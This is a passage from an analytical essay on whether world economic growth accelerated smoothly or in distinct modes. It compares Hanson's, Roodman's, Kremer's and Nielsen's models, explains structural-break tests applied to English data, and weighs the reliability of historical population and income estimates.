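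The number of years the new mode's weight takes to rise from 10% to 90% is 4.4 divided by the product of a and the gap between the two annual growth rates. With the 4% gap in the example above, that is 110 years if a is 1 and 220 years if a is 0.5.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum of four) | Became the largest | Doubling time (CES) | Became the largest | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
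| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |
| *Average error* | 1.8% | | 1.7% | | |

Hanson prefers the CES model to the plain sum, although both have eight adjustable constants and the CES model fits only slightly better. Its values of a imply that farming took over in about 2,400 years, rather than the 5,800 a plain sum would have needed, and that industry is taking about 430 years rather than 40. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farming.

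The labels don't fit literally. In the CES model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, long after farms stopped producing most of the world's output. Hanson suggests that the new mode may be science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double, so journals fit the pattern of a small, fast-growing sector. But he also lists important discoveries, which doubled every 20 years, and American engineers, who doubled every 10. With that many measures, one was likely to match, and he calls the evidence weak.

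To test the forecasts, Hanson refitted both models to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put industry's takeover in 2060. The first result is impressive, but Hanson already knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose four terms.

The years since Hanson wrote are a fairer test of his models. His fitted constants imply that world output should have grown 3.1-fold between 2000 and 2025 in his sum-of-exponentials model, and 3.8-fold in his CES model, which has growth rising to 5.7% a year and eventually to 11%. Output actually grew about 2.4-fold. Both models therefore overpredict recent growth, as Roodman's curve does, but by less.

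### Forecasting from two transitions

In the CES model, farmers grew 246 times as fast as hunters, and industry grows 144 times as fast as farmers. Hanson added a third speed-up by treating the evolution of animal brains as the mode before hunting. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunters grew about 150 times as fast as that. He calculated that a similar speed-up next would cut the doubling time from industry's 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which of the three it matched.

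He worked through a case in which a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks starts to have a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson's forecasts have varied a good deal. He announced an early version, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), to a mailing list in June of that year.

| Version | Next doubling time |
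|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years |
| May 2000, sum of four exponentials | 2.6 weeks to four years |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| October 2000, abstract | "days, not years" |
| Later article, quoted by Foresight Institute | A week to a month |

The two forecasts from May 2000 use the same data. The sum gives longer times because it splits industrialisation into two smaller speed-ups, and a repeat of either would speed up growth much less. In the later article, Hanson expects growth to speed up by 60 to 250 times from today's doubling time of 15 years. That would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, not a week to a month. The shorter range roughly matches a start from the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, a speed the economy has not reached.

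The narrow range in the CES forecast also depends on including brain size. If speed-ups are random draws from a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for quantities that vary by multiples, the two human transitions alone give a 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time of about an hour and a half to seven years. The upper end would mean no speed-up. Including brain size narrows the interval to between half a week and seven weeks. But Hanson acknowledges that brain size and economic output are not directly comparable.

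The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the CES model puts its end in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson wrote. Matching brain growth instead gives 2072, and counting the doublings of each mode separately gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode was likely within a century. A simpler calculation gives a lower probability. Two transitions in about 27 doublings of output suggest a chance of roughly 7% per doubling. At 3% growth, output doubles a little over four times in a century, so the chance of a new mode in that time is just under 30%.

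### An endless series of modes

An endless series of exponential growth modes can reach infinite output in a finite time, although no single mode can. Suppose each mode lasts nine doublings, the first doubling time is 15 years, and each mode grows a hundred times as fast as the one before. The first mode lasts 135 years, the second 16 months, the third five days and the fourth 71 minutes. All the modes together take 135/(1 − 1/100) years, or about 136, and output is then infinite. Roodman points out that Hanson's approach starts from exponential growth but produces superexponential growth if the series is extended this way.

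In this example, each mode multiplies output by 512 and the growth rate by 100. The growth rate therefore rises as output to the power of ln(100)/ln(512). The steps follow a hyperbola with this scale exponent, B = 0.74, which is between Roodman's estimate and Kremer's. A series of separate modes and a hyperbola can therefore have the same overall trend but very different growth between the steps.

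Even if each mode were only 10% faster than the last, the series would end after about 1,500 years. With modes of equal length, growth avoids a blow-up only if the speed-ups shrink towards zero.

Foresight Institute proposes a series that does this. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, so each speed-up might be a quarter of the one before. The next would be 15-fold, giving a doubling time of one year. Dividing by four every time would soon turn speed-ups into slowdowns, so the essay suggests that the factors should level out at 1. One way is to divide only the part of each factor above 1. The factors after 15 are then 4.5, 1.9, 1.2 and so on, and the doubling time never falls below about a month. Once the factors are close to 1, growth is practically exponential.

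The essay calls its argument for the one-year figure a "shot in the dark". It supports the figure by noting that computers and the internet have been doubling about once a year, just as scientific papers doubled every 15 years before the whole economy did. But the rule that speed-ups shrink by a factor of four comes from a single comparison, between 250 and 60. With the CES model's figures of 246 and 144, the next speed-up would be 84-fold and the doubling time about four weeks.

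### One process or several?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) considered whether growth followed a single accelerating curve or whether the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how growth works. He found the historical statistics too poor to decide between them, so his case for a distinct change rests mostly on other evidence.

Most prominent economic historians think the growth mode changed between farming and industry. Industrialisation began in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people, made very little technological progress in the same period. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce faster invention. Countries' growth also differs greatly for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its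 history. If bad institutions can hold back a modern country that much, other obstacles could have held back every country before 1800.

The sources of growth changed too. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading new crops and acquiring draft animals, which mobile foragers could not accumulate in the same way. They got most of their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited their energy supply until fossil fuels removed that constraint. Garfinkel concedes that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain why world growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800. He attributes much of that rise to wider trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes.

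In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano defended continuous acceleration with random shocks. He objected mainly that a series of exponentials has too many adjustable constants. Roodman's equation has four, including one for the size of the shocks, whereas Hanson's models have eight and don't include shocks. A model with more constants can fit more possible histories, so it is less surprising when it fits the actual one. Christiano had also fitted curves to simulated growth from continuous, random processes, and found that two spliced exponentials often fitted well even though nothing in the simulation had changed abruptly.

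This is a good argument against Hanson's particular fits, but a weaker one against growth modes in general. A model that drew every mode's length and speed-up from shared distributions would need about five constants, regardless of the number of modes.

Garfinkel pointed out the opposite mistake. Fitting Roodman's kind of equation to a history with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards gives a B clearly above zero, although growth changed only once. A positive B for the whole record therefore doesn't establish that growth accelerated throughout. Roodman replied that a wrong model produces long runs of errors in the same direction, and that Kremer had checked for these. Roodman's own equation does badly on that test because its successive errors are correlated.

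Christiano accepts that farming may have been a genuine break. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If only the amount they make increases, total growth must speed up as that amount becomes a larger share of the total, as in the two-sector example. He is less convinced that industry was a break, because historians offer too many explanations for it. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including education, energy, finance and organised research. If all seven matter and they changed at different times, the growth rate should have risen smoothly.

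Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, perhaps because one set off another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that a trade boom made English wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth inventing in England first. The research that followed kept growth going and spread to other countries.

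Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about what would have happened without Britain. Christiano suspects that China would have industrialised within a few centuries, a delay too short to matter in models with random variations of about 500 years. Garfinkel replies that historians see few signs that China was heading towards industrialisation. Its population was growing fast, largely because of new crops, but by one set of estimates its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840.

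Another commenter, the economic historian Anton Howes, doubted that smooth exponentials describe the underlying process. A new technology such as the tractor raises output as farms adopt it, and the gains end once every farm has done so. In his view, what looks like exponential growth is a long series of these one-time gains, and growth is faster when they come closer together or affect a larger part of the economy. If he's right, a growth mode is a period in which such gains happened to arrive at a steady pace, and that pace may not last.

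Roodman agreed with most of Christiano's points but conceded that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". He also put significant weight on the possibility that they are all behind us. He still objects on theoretical grounds that Hanson's sum, taken literally, implies that every later mode was already present two million years ago and only took time to become visible. In the four-term fit, the industrial term in AD 1 is less than 10⁻²⁷ of one person's output. Roodman wants an equation in which the present state of the economy determines when the next step comes, but he has not seen a simple one.

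Hanson had suggested, as a possible answer, that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that the chance of discovering one might rise with the economy's size. Either way, the steps would depend on the level of output, as acceleration does in Kremer's model. The economy would then go through distinct modes for much the same reason that Roodman's curve rises.

### Telling the two models apart

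The models differ most about the long period between the two transitions. In Hanson's CES model, growth stays near 0.08% a year from about 3000 BC to 1300, while output rises about 26-fold. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, the same rise in output should have made growth six times as fast.

The test depends heavily on estimates for a few early dates, even though a sixfold difference should be easy to detect. Christiano calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the earlier increase at that rate would be a hundredfold, which is believable. Starting the comparison in 3000 BC would also be fairer, because Christiano's starts in 10,000 BC and so includes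 the switch to farming, when growth was speeding up in Hanson's model too.

Records from separate regions could also help. Radiocarbon evidence suggests that several regional populations grew in sharp bursts, which archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspects that archaeologists chose the starting dates by looking at when population rose, and Garfinkel doesn't rule this out. To settle the question, archaeologists would have to date intensive farming from seeds and tools, without using population data, and then check whether growth repeatedly jumped soon afterwards. That pattern would favour distinct growth modes, while jumps at unrelated times would look more like random shocks.

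Researchers could also test the models against each other by adding random shocks to both, fitting them at each date using only earlier data, and comparing the probabilities they assign to what happened next. This would deal with Christiano's objection about extra constants, because a model that matches the past by luck usually predicts badly. Hanson's models can't be tested this way as they stand, because they have no shocks and so give no probabilities. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

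Future growth will be easier to measure than past growth. Every further doubling at about 3% a year counts against continuous acceleration, whereas a theory of separate modes allows long periods of steady growth. If growth speeds up, Hanson's model implies that a small sector will already have been growing at roughly the new rate for some time, as journals did before the industrial economy. Roodman's equation has no sectors, and the whole economy speeds up as it gets larger.

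## Can the start of faster growth be dated?

The models discussed so far put the switch to industry at very different dates. Yakovenko's two population curves cross in 1693. Industry became the largest mode in 1903 in Hanson's sum of exponentials, but only in 2020 in his CES model. Each date comes from a formula that covers a very long stretch of history. Economists who want to date a change in growth usually run a structural-break test, which needs only a trend before the date and a trend after it.

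### How a break test works

The simplest version starts with a plot of ln y, on which steady growth is a straight line. Fit one line to all the data, square each point's distance from it, and add up the squares to get S₁. Then pick a date, fit separate lines before and after it, and add up the squares again to get S₂. Two lines nearly always fit better than one, even if nothing changed, because they have more constants to adjust. The F statistic allows for this:

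F = ((S₁ − S₂)/q) / (S₂/(n − k)).

Here q is the number of extra constants, n is the number of observations, and k is the total number of constants in the two-line model. A large F means that adding the second line reduces the error by more than would usually happen by chance.

Textbook thresholds for F apply only if the date was chosen without using the data. In practice, people look at the graph first, or they try every date and keep the one with the largest F. Richard Quandt suggested the second method in 1960, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). Choosing among many dates makes a large F much more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher.

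In *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1988), the economist Lawrence Christiano worked out how much higher the threshold for detecting a break in the trend of American output from 1948 to 1987 should be. He simulated 1,000 histories in which the trend never broke. The textbook threshold for the test statistic, which should be exceeded by chance only 5% of the time, was 3.1. It should have been 5.5 for a date fixed in advance near the middle of the period, and 10.2 for the date with the highest statistic. To reach 10.2, fitting separate trends before and after the date had to cut the squared errors by 12%, compared with 4% for the textbook threshold. The real data had five peaks above 3.1, including one in 1973, the year of the first oil shock. But the highest was only 6.1, and a search through histories without a break finds a peak at least that high about 40% of the time.

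Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the method to several breaks. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst first tests for no breaks against one or more. If the test rejects "no breaks", the analyst keeps the best single break and looks for another on either side of it, then keeps two and looks for a third, continuing until no new break passes the threshold. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% threshold for each of up to five tests, to limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%.

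The algorithm in Bai and Perron (2003), *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, does not need to try every combination of break dates. Six hundred years of data allow about five billion ways to place four breaks, but they contain only about 180,000 different stretches of consecutive years. The algorithm calculates the error for each stretch once and uses those errors to find the best combination.

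Each stretch must also have a minimum length, usually 15% of the whole series. For annual data from 1270 to 1913, that is 97 years. The procedure therefore can't find two breaks half a century apart, or a break in the last 97 years of the data.

### Breaks that aren't there

A break test compares how well one straight line and two straight lines fit the data. If the true path is a smooth curve, two lines will fit better, and the test will report a break even though the curve has no corner.

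If the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, ln y is a parabola. The squared error of the best straight line through a stretch of parabola grows as the fifth power of the stretch's length. Cutting the series in half and fitting a line to each half therefore leaves 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one-sixteenth, of the error. Any other cut leaves more, so the best break is always in the middle. A series from 1700 to 1900 would break in 1800, and adding the twentieth century would move the break to 1850. The date depends on the range of the data, as it does with knee-finding software. More lines would reduce the error further, so with accurate data the procedure would keep finding breaks until the segments were too short to divide.

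A random walk can also create the appearance of a break, because each year's shock stays in the level for good and a run of lucky years looks like a new trend. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed that an analyst can find a break near the middle of such a series when there is none, and Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved this mathematically. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, found that a standard criterion for choosing the number of breaks gives too many. Strong autocorrelation, a less extreme form of persistence, also makes false breaks more likely if the threshold isn't adjusted for it. Boldea and Hall know of no theory of how the sequential procedure behaves when the series is a random walk.

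This matters for long-run growth because Roodman's equation has both features, a smoothly rising growth rate and shocks with lasting effects. A break test that rejects a single exponential is therefore no evidence for Hanson's growth modes over Roodman's curve. To support Hanson's modes, the two-line model would have to outperform an accelerating curve.

### England's many starting dates

England has the best records for testing this. Until the 1980s, the standard estimate, by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, was that British income per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to about 0.5%, largely by giving less weight to cotton, which had grown much faster than most industries. The lower estimate means that Britain was already richer before the Industrial Revolution, so some of the growth must have come earlier. However, Pereira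 (2010) ran break tests on separate industries and found that output growth sped up in most of them, not just in cotton and iron.

Stephen Broadberry and colleagues then rebuilt the series from 1270 to 1870 by estimating the yearly output of farming, industry and services. In their figures, output per person grew about 0.2% a year on average in the five centuries before industrialisation. They described the changes in growth but did not test them formally.

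Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, took these figures as given, extended them to 1913 and fitted connected straight segments to the logarithm of each series. They also allowed the level to change at the Black Death, which reached England in 1348.

| Series | Breaks after the Black Death | Growth per year in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1476, 1781 | −0.15%, 0.60%, 2.04% |
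| Output per person | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03%, 0.84%, 0.27%, 1.03% |
| Industrial output | 1446, 1781 | −0.34%, 0.67%, 2.66% |
| Industrial output per person | 1663, 1822 | 0.15%, 0.63%, 1.62% |

Growth was uneven, so the 0.2% average describes it poorly. Output per person barely grew before 1663, apart from a 36% jump when the Black Death left more land for each survivor. That jump accounts for about a third of the growth between 1270 and 1770, and the years after 1663 account for more than half.

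Output per person began growing faster in 1663, but total output has no break then. Total output grew at about the same rate for three centuries, so output per person must have sped up because population stopped growing. After 1781 total output accelerated, but population grew so fast that output per person didn't accelerate until 1822. Britain's singularity therefore dates to about 1781 if it is defined by growth in total output, or some forty years later if it is defined by living standards.

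Crafts and Mills chose these dates by eye, starting from the account by Broadberry and colleagues, so the dates are less precise than they look. They had avoided the automatic methods because those weren't designed for a line with corners and tend to assume that one year's error is unrelated to the next. The usual minimum length for a segment would also have ruled out their dates for output per person, since 1663 and 1707 are 44 years apart and 1822 is 91 years from the end of the data. But their margins of error treat the dates as known, so the 95% interval for growth after 1822, from 0.97% to 1.09%, doesn't account for the search for dates, which Lawrence Christiano showed to be very important.

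Much of the precision also comes from assuming straight-line trends. Crafts and Mills first used the Hodrick–Prescott filter to fit a smooth trend whose growth rate could drift. The resulting growth estimates had standard errors of about 0.8 percentage points. No two periods differed significantly, and even nineteenth-century growth was not significantly above zero.

For total output, Crafts and Mills also replaced the last straight line with a cubic curve, which fitted better. Its constants imply that growth jumped from about 0.6% to 1.4% in 1781, climbed to 2.3% by 1857 and then declined. So Britain's industrialisation may have involved both a sudden jump in growth and a gradual rise. They didn't test whether one smooth curve from the Middle Ages onwards could fit the data without the jump.

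David Greasley, Jakob Madsen and Mark Wohar had already looked for exactly two breaks in Broadberry's estimates and found them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills call this analysis superficial. It used data up to 2011, a century beyond the end of Crafts and Mills's series, and a longer series tends to move the last break later if growth is still changing gradually.

### Productivity instead of output

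Output per person is a misleading guide to progress in a Malthusian economy because it can rise either when people invent something or when a plague reduces the population. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) tried to separate these causes using the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, averaged over each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s.

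Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not risen in the meantime, because the same number of workers should then have earned more. After 1630, wages were higher than they had been earlier at the same population.

To measure the change, Bouscasse and colleagues needed to know how much a larger population depresses wages. They estimated this by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. In their simplest model, a 1% larger population lowered wages by 0.7%. They attributed any wage change that population didn't explain to productivity. They assumed one break in productivity growth in 1810, for the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the date of another, between 1550 and 1800, from the data.

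The most likely date for the break is 1600. The simplest model gives a 60% chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. The data raised these chances only modestly, from the 35% and 50% implied by treating all 26 decades as equally likely. The fuller models also strongly favour 1600. But all the models assumed that there was a break, so they would have produced a most likely date even if productivity had risen gradually.

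The growth rates are much less settled than the date.

| Model | Productivity growth, about 1600 to 1810 | Productivity growth after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% per decade | 19% per decade |
| With capital | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land becoming less important | 2% | 5% |

All three models give zero growth before 1600. In the last one, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, coal made the economy less dependent on land. By 1850, coal supplied 92% of the energy used in England and Wales, where most energy had once come from fields and forests. Population growth therefore lowered wages less, so less productivity growth is needed to explain why wages rose. The change in total output is just as large, but in this model much of it comes from the reduced dependence on land.

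The growth estimates also fell as the research went on. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gave 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023) gave 3% for 1600 to 1760, and their published article (2025) gives 2%. All three versions date the start of growth to 1600.

The economic historian Gregory Clark had estimated productivity from incomes and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. Part of the difference comes from an error in Clark's 2010 series, which created a false fall of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. The rest comes from different prices and different estimates of how much land, labour and capital each contribute to output.

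The English studies are more consistent than the start dates they give suggest. They measure different things, and all except Clark's productivity series show growth starting in the seventeenth century or a little before, with faster growth around the Industrial Revolution.

### Is the break an illusion?

Ron Nielsen, of Griffith University in Australia, thinks economic growth had no break that could be dated. In *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2016), he plotted 1 divided by world output, as Yakovenko later did for population, using the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. Nielsen found that the plot fell in a straight line from AD 1000 to 1955, as it does for a hyperbola, and that the line implied a blow-up in 1972. He concluded that people mistake the steep end of a hyperbola for a takeoff, and that the Industrial Revolution "had no impact on changing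 the economic growth trajectory".

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) adds that nobody can calculate when a hyperbola changes from slow to fast. That is correct, because the position of its knee depends on the units. But it doesn't establish that historical growth followed a hyperbola.

Nielsen's curve implies growth of 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820 and 0.8% from 1820 to 1870, the same as in Roodman's data. From 1870 to 1913, however, it implies 1.3%, when the actual rate was 2.1%. By 1913, world output was more than a third above the curve. This gap is hard to see because the plot shows reciprocals, which are tiny when output is large, so the gap in 1913 is less than 2% of the plot's height. Nielsen notes that reciprocals magnify errors where output is small, but they also shrink errors in the industrial era, where a break would be. Maddison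 also has no world total between 1700 and 1820, so a corner in 1781 would fall between two points.

The British figures don't look like Nielsen's hyperbola for Western Europe, which runs from 1500 to 1900 and blows up in 1929. On that curve, growth triples from 0.2% a year in 1477 to 0.7% in 1781, while Crafts and Mills fitted British growth over those three centuries with a constant 0.6%. Growth on the curve then keeps rising until 1900, but British growth peaked in the 1850s. Britain is only part of Western Europe, though. Adding together countries that industrialised at different times blurs their breaks, so a smooth regional total could still come from countries that each had a sharp break.

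Nielsen's own fits also contain breaks. He needs two hyperbolas for Africa, and the constant that sets the pace of growth is 4.2 times as high after 1820 as before. He doesn't count this as a takeoff because the economy was already growing. That is a fair objection to the theory he is attacking, Oded Galor's unified growth theory, in which economies escape from stagnation. But a growth-rate break only requires growth to change, so the change in Africa counts as one.

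AI Impacts has no settled view. Its *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) lists the work of Roodman, Garfinkel and Hanson, and adds a "very crude" plot of the doubling time of world output against the level of output. In that plot, industrialisation looks almost perfectly on trend. This counts against industrialisation being a freak event, but not against a break, since a series of separate growth modes can follow the same trend as a hyperbola.

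### Farming began more than once

The test can be repeated for farming, because people domesticated plants independently in southwest Asia, China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America, thousands of years apart. If farming causes a break in growth, each region should have its own break.

World population totals are little help in dating the start of faster growth. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fits one hyperbola to the period from 10,000 to 500 BC, with growth rising smoothly from 0.01% to 0.25% a year. But by AD 500 growth had fallen to 0.06%, and he had to start a second, slower curve.

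To estimate how a single region's population changed, archaeologists count radiocarbon dates. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so the number of dated remains from each century should roughly follow population. But older material has had longer to decay, so even a constant population would seem to grow. Archaeologists also date what interests them, and irregularities in converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years can create false peaks. To allow for some of these biases, researchers simulate many sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and check whether the real count goes outside the simulated range.

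In 2013, Stephen Shennan and colleagues used this method on central and northwestern Europe. In many regions, population boomed after farming arrived and then collapsed, with no clear link to climate. Neither Hanson's steady farming mode nor a smooth hyperbola has this boom-and-bust shape.

In 2016, Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly compared long-run averages instead. They found that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year for thousands of years, the same rate as European societies that were taking up farming. At that rate, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, compared with 224,000 years in Hanson's estimate for hunters. If the American foragers were typical, growth had sped up more than a hundredfold before farming, perhaps when the Ice Age ended, and the second-to-last singularity is usually dated to the wrong event.

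The two findings are compatible, because a long average can hide a sharp break. A population that grows by 0.7% a year for 300 years becomes eight times as large. If it then stops growing for 2,700 years, its average growth over the whole 3,000 years is 0.07% a year.

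## How reliable are the historical statistics?

Kremer, Hanson, Roodman and Nielsen drew different conclusions about world growth from largely the same numbers. Historians can check one set of records against another for England, but they have almost nothing to check for most of the world before 1800, and researchers have filled the gap by copying, adjusting and extending one another's estimates. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compared six population series and two income series and found the quality of every long-run population estimate "surprisingly poor".

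### Where the numbers come from

For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman use three figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. These figures are based on guesses about population density. For 300,000 BC, Deevey assumed that people occupied 85 million square kilometres, with 0.012 people per square kilometre.

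Hanson rejected Deevey's population figures as old speculation, but one of the two estimates he used instead seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. Roodman noticed that Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, had multiplied 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre and got half a million. The correct answer is 9.7 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. With the corrected figure, population would have grown much faster than Hanson assumed until about 750,000 BC, and then shrunk by more than half before farming began.

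Genetic evidence doesn't settle the size of early human populations. Geneticists estimated an "effective" population of 18,500 for 1.2 million years ago, but this is a measure of genetic diversity, and converting it to a headcount requires another assumption. Scientific American reported a headcount of 55,500, less than half of Deevey's figure for 1 million BC.

Nearly everyone relies on the *Atlas of World Population History*, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), for population figures from 10,000 BC to 1500. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) examines how they got their figures. They often started from a country's first modern census and estimated backwards, which can work well when there are good records. For England, Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841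 census and used estimates of births, deaths and migration to calculate the population back to 1541.

Most countries have no such records, so McEvedy and Jones guessed. They assumed the same population growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries, and set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their figures go back to 400 BC. They half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes pulled numbers out of the sky. If their errors were independent, many would cancel in the world total, but countries given the same guessed growth rate are likely to have errors in the same direction, which add up.

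Later series mostly repeat these figures. HYDE, a database of past population and land use, is nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones for the period before the twentieth century. Roodman avoided HYDE's population figures because many are interpolations, which make a series look more informative than it is. Maddison also used McEvedy and Jones extensively for dates before 1500, though Guinnane found that he had revised 23% of their country figures for AD 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

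Agreement between series is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben criticised other authors for assuming that ancient populations grew roughly exponentially. Newberry quotes Biraben's description of his own method: "we drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past."

Income estimates are scarcer still. Maddison's begin in AD 1. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) extends estimates of world output back a million years by inferring income from population growth. In a Malthusian economy, faster population growth suggests higher income. De Long found that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with another $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars. He then applied this ratio to Kremer's population figures.

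Roodman doubts that a relationship from when the world was escaping Malthusian limits also held while those limits were in force. Maddison's later estimates support him. De Long's method gives a rise in income from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimates a fall from $467 to $453.

Roodman built his own series, which has 24 income figures for dates before 1500. Two come from Maddison, four are an assumed subsistence income of $400, and Roodman interpolated the other 18 by making income rise and fall with population. As a result, income in the series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made European survivors richer.

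| Period | Population in Roodman's series | Income per person | HYDE's margin of error for population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BC | Assumed density times area | Assumed | – |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Mostly judgement and working backwards | Interpolated from an assumed starting value | 95% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 |
| AD 1 to 1500 | The same, with a few old censuses | Estimates for three dates, otherwise interpolated | 50% in AD 850 |
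| 1500 to 1820 | Country studies, with gaps filled by judgement | Estimates | 25% in 1700, 10% in 1800 |
| 1820 to 1950 | More and more censuses | Estimates | 5% in 1900 |
| Since 1950 | Mostly censuses and UN estimates | Mostly official statistics | 1% in 2000 |

The margins are partly expert judgement, and HYDE's compilers don't give the probability that the true figure lies inside them. They also give a second set, twice as wide, whose lower limit for AD 1 would be a negative population. Garfinkel recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

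### How many people were alive in AD 1?

McEvedy and Jones put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averaged ln(170/4)/10,000, or 0.037% a year, before AD 1 and ln(425/170)/1,500, or 0.061% a year, from then until 1500. *How many people have ever lived on earth?* (1995) gives 300 million for AD 1. With that figure and the other two unchanged, the growth rate falls from 0.043% to 0.023% a year instead of rising.

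| People in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth sped up by almost two-thirds if the lower figure is right, but nearly halved if the higher one is. The change from speeding up to slowing down comes at 231 million, only 36% above McEvedy and Jones's figure. That is within HYDE's 75% margin, which extends to 298 million.

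The comparison also depends on its starting date. McEvedy and Jones estimate that there were 5 million people in 5000 BC. By their figures, population grew by an average of 0.071% a year from then until AD 1, and more slowly afterwards. The first row of the table shows an acceleration because it includes the five thousand years before 5000 BC, when population hardly grew. Growth in those years is also uncertain. De Long mentions an estimate for 5000 BC, by Kenneth Blaxter, that is about eight times everyone else's. If it is right, population grew faster before 5000 BC than in the five thousand years after.

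### Fitting a curve to a curve

Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying that they chose a low population estimate for AD 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees describes human population growth. The demographers John Caldwell and Thomas Schindlmayr called this a "dangerous circularity". Anyone who fits a growth model to the series will partly recover the curve that McEvedy and Jones assumed.

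It's unclear which theory this favours. Assuming exponential growth should support Hanson's steady farming mode. But a low figure for AD 1 also makes growth in the following centuries look faster, which supports Kremer's hyperbola if the comparison starts in 10,000 BC.

A second circularity arises when economists use population as a stand-in for output. Where McEvedy and Jones had no counts, they often estimated how many people an economy of that kind could support, so a researcher who uses their figures to measure the economy is measuring what they already assumed about it. Maddison preferred their African figures to earlier ones because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", but Guinnane points out that neither he nor they offered independent evidence of that growth.

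De Long calculated income from population growth for the years before Maddison's data begin, so his output figures for that period contain no separate information about income. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits a growth curve to his series and gets a scale exponent B between 0.5 and 0.75. For the premodern period, that result mostly reflects Kremer's population figures, which rely on McEvedy and Jones.

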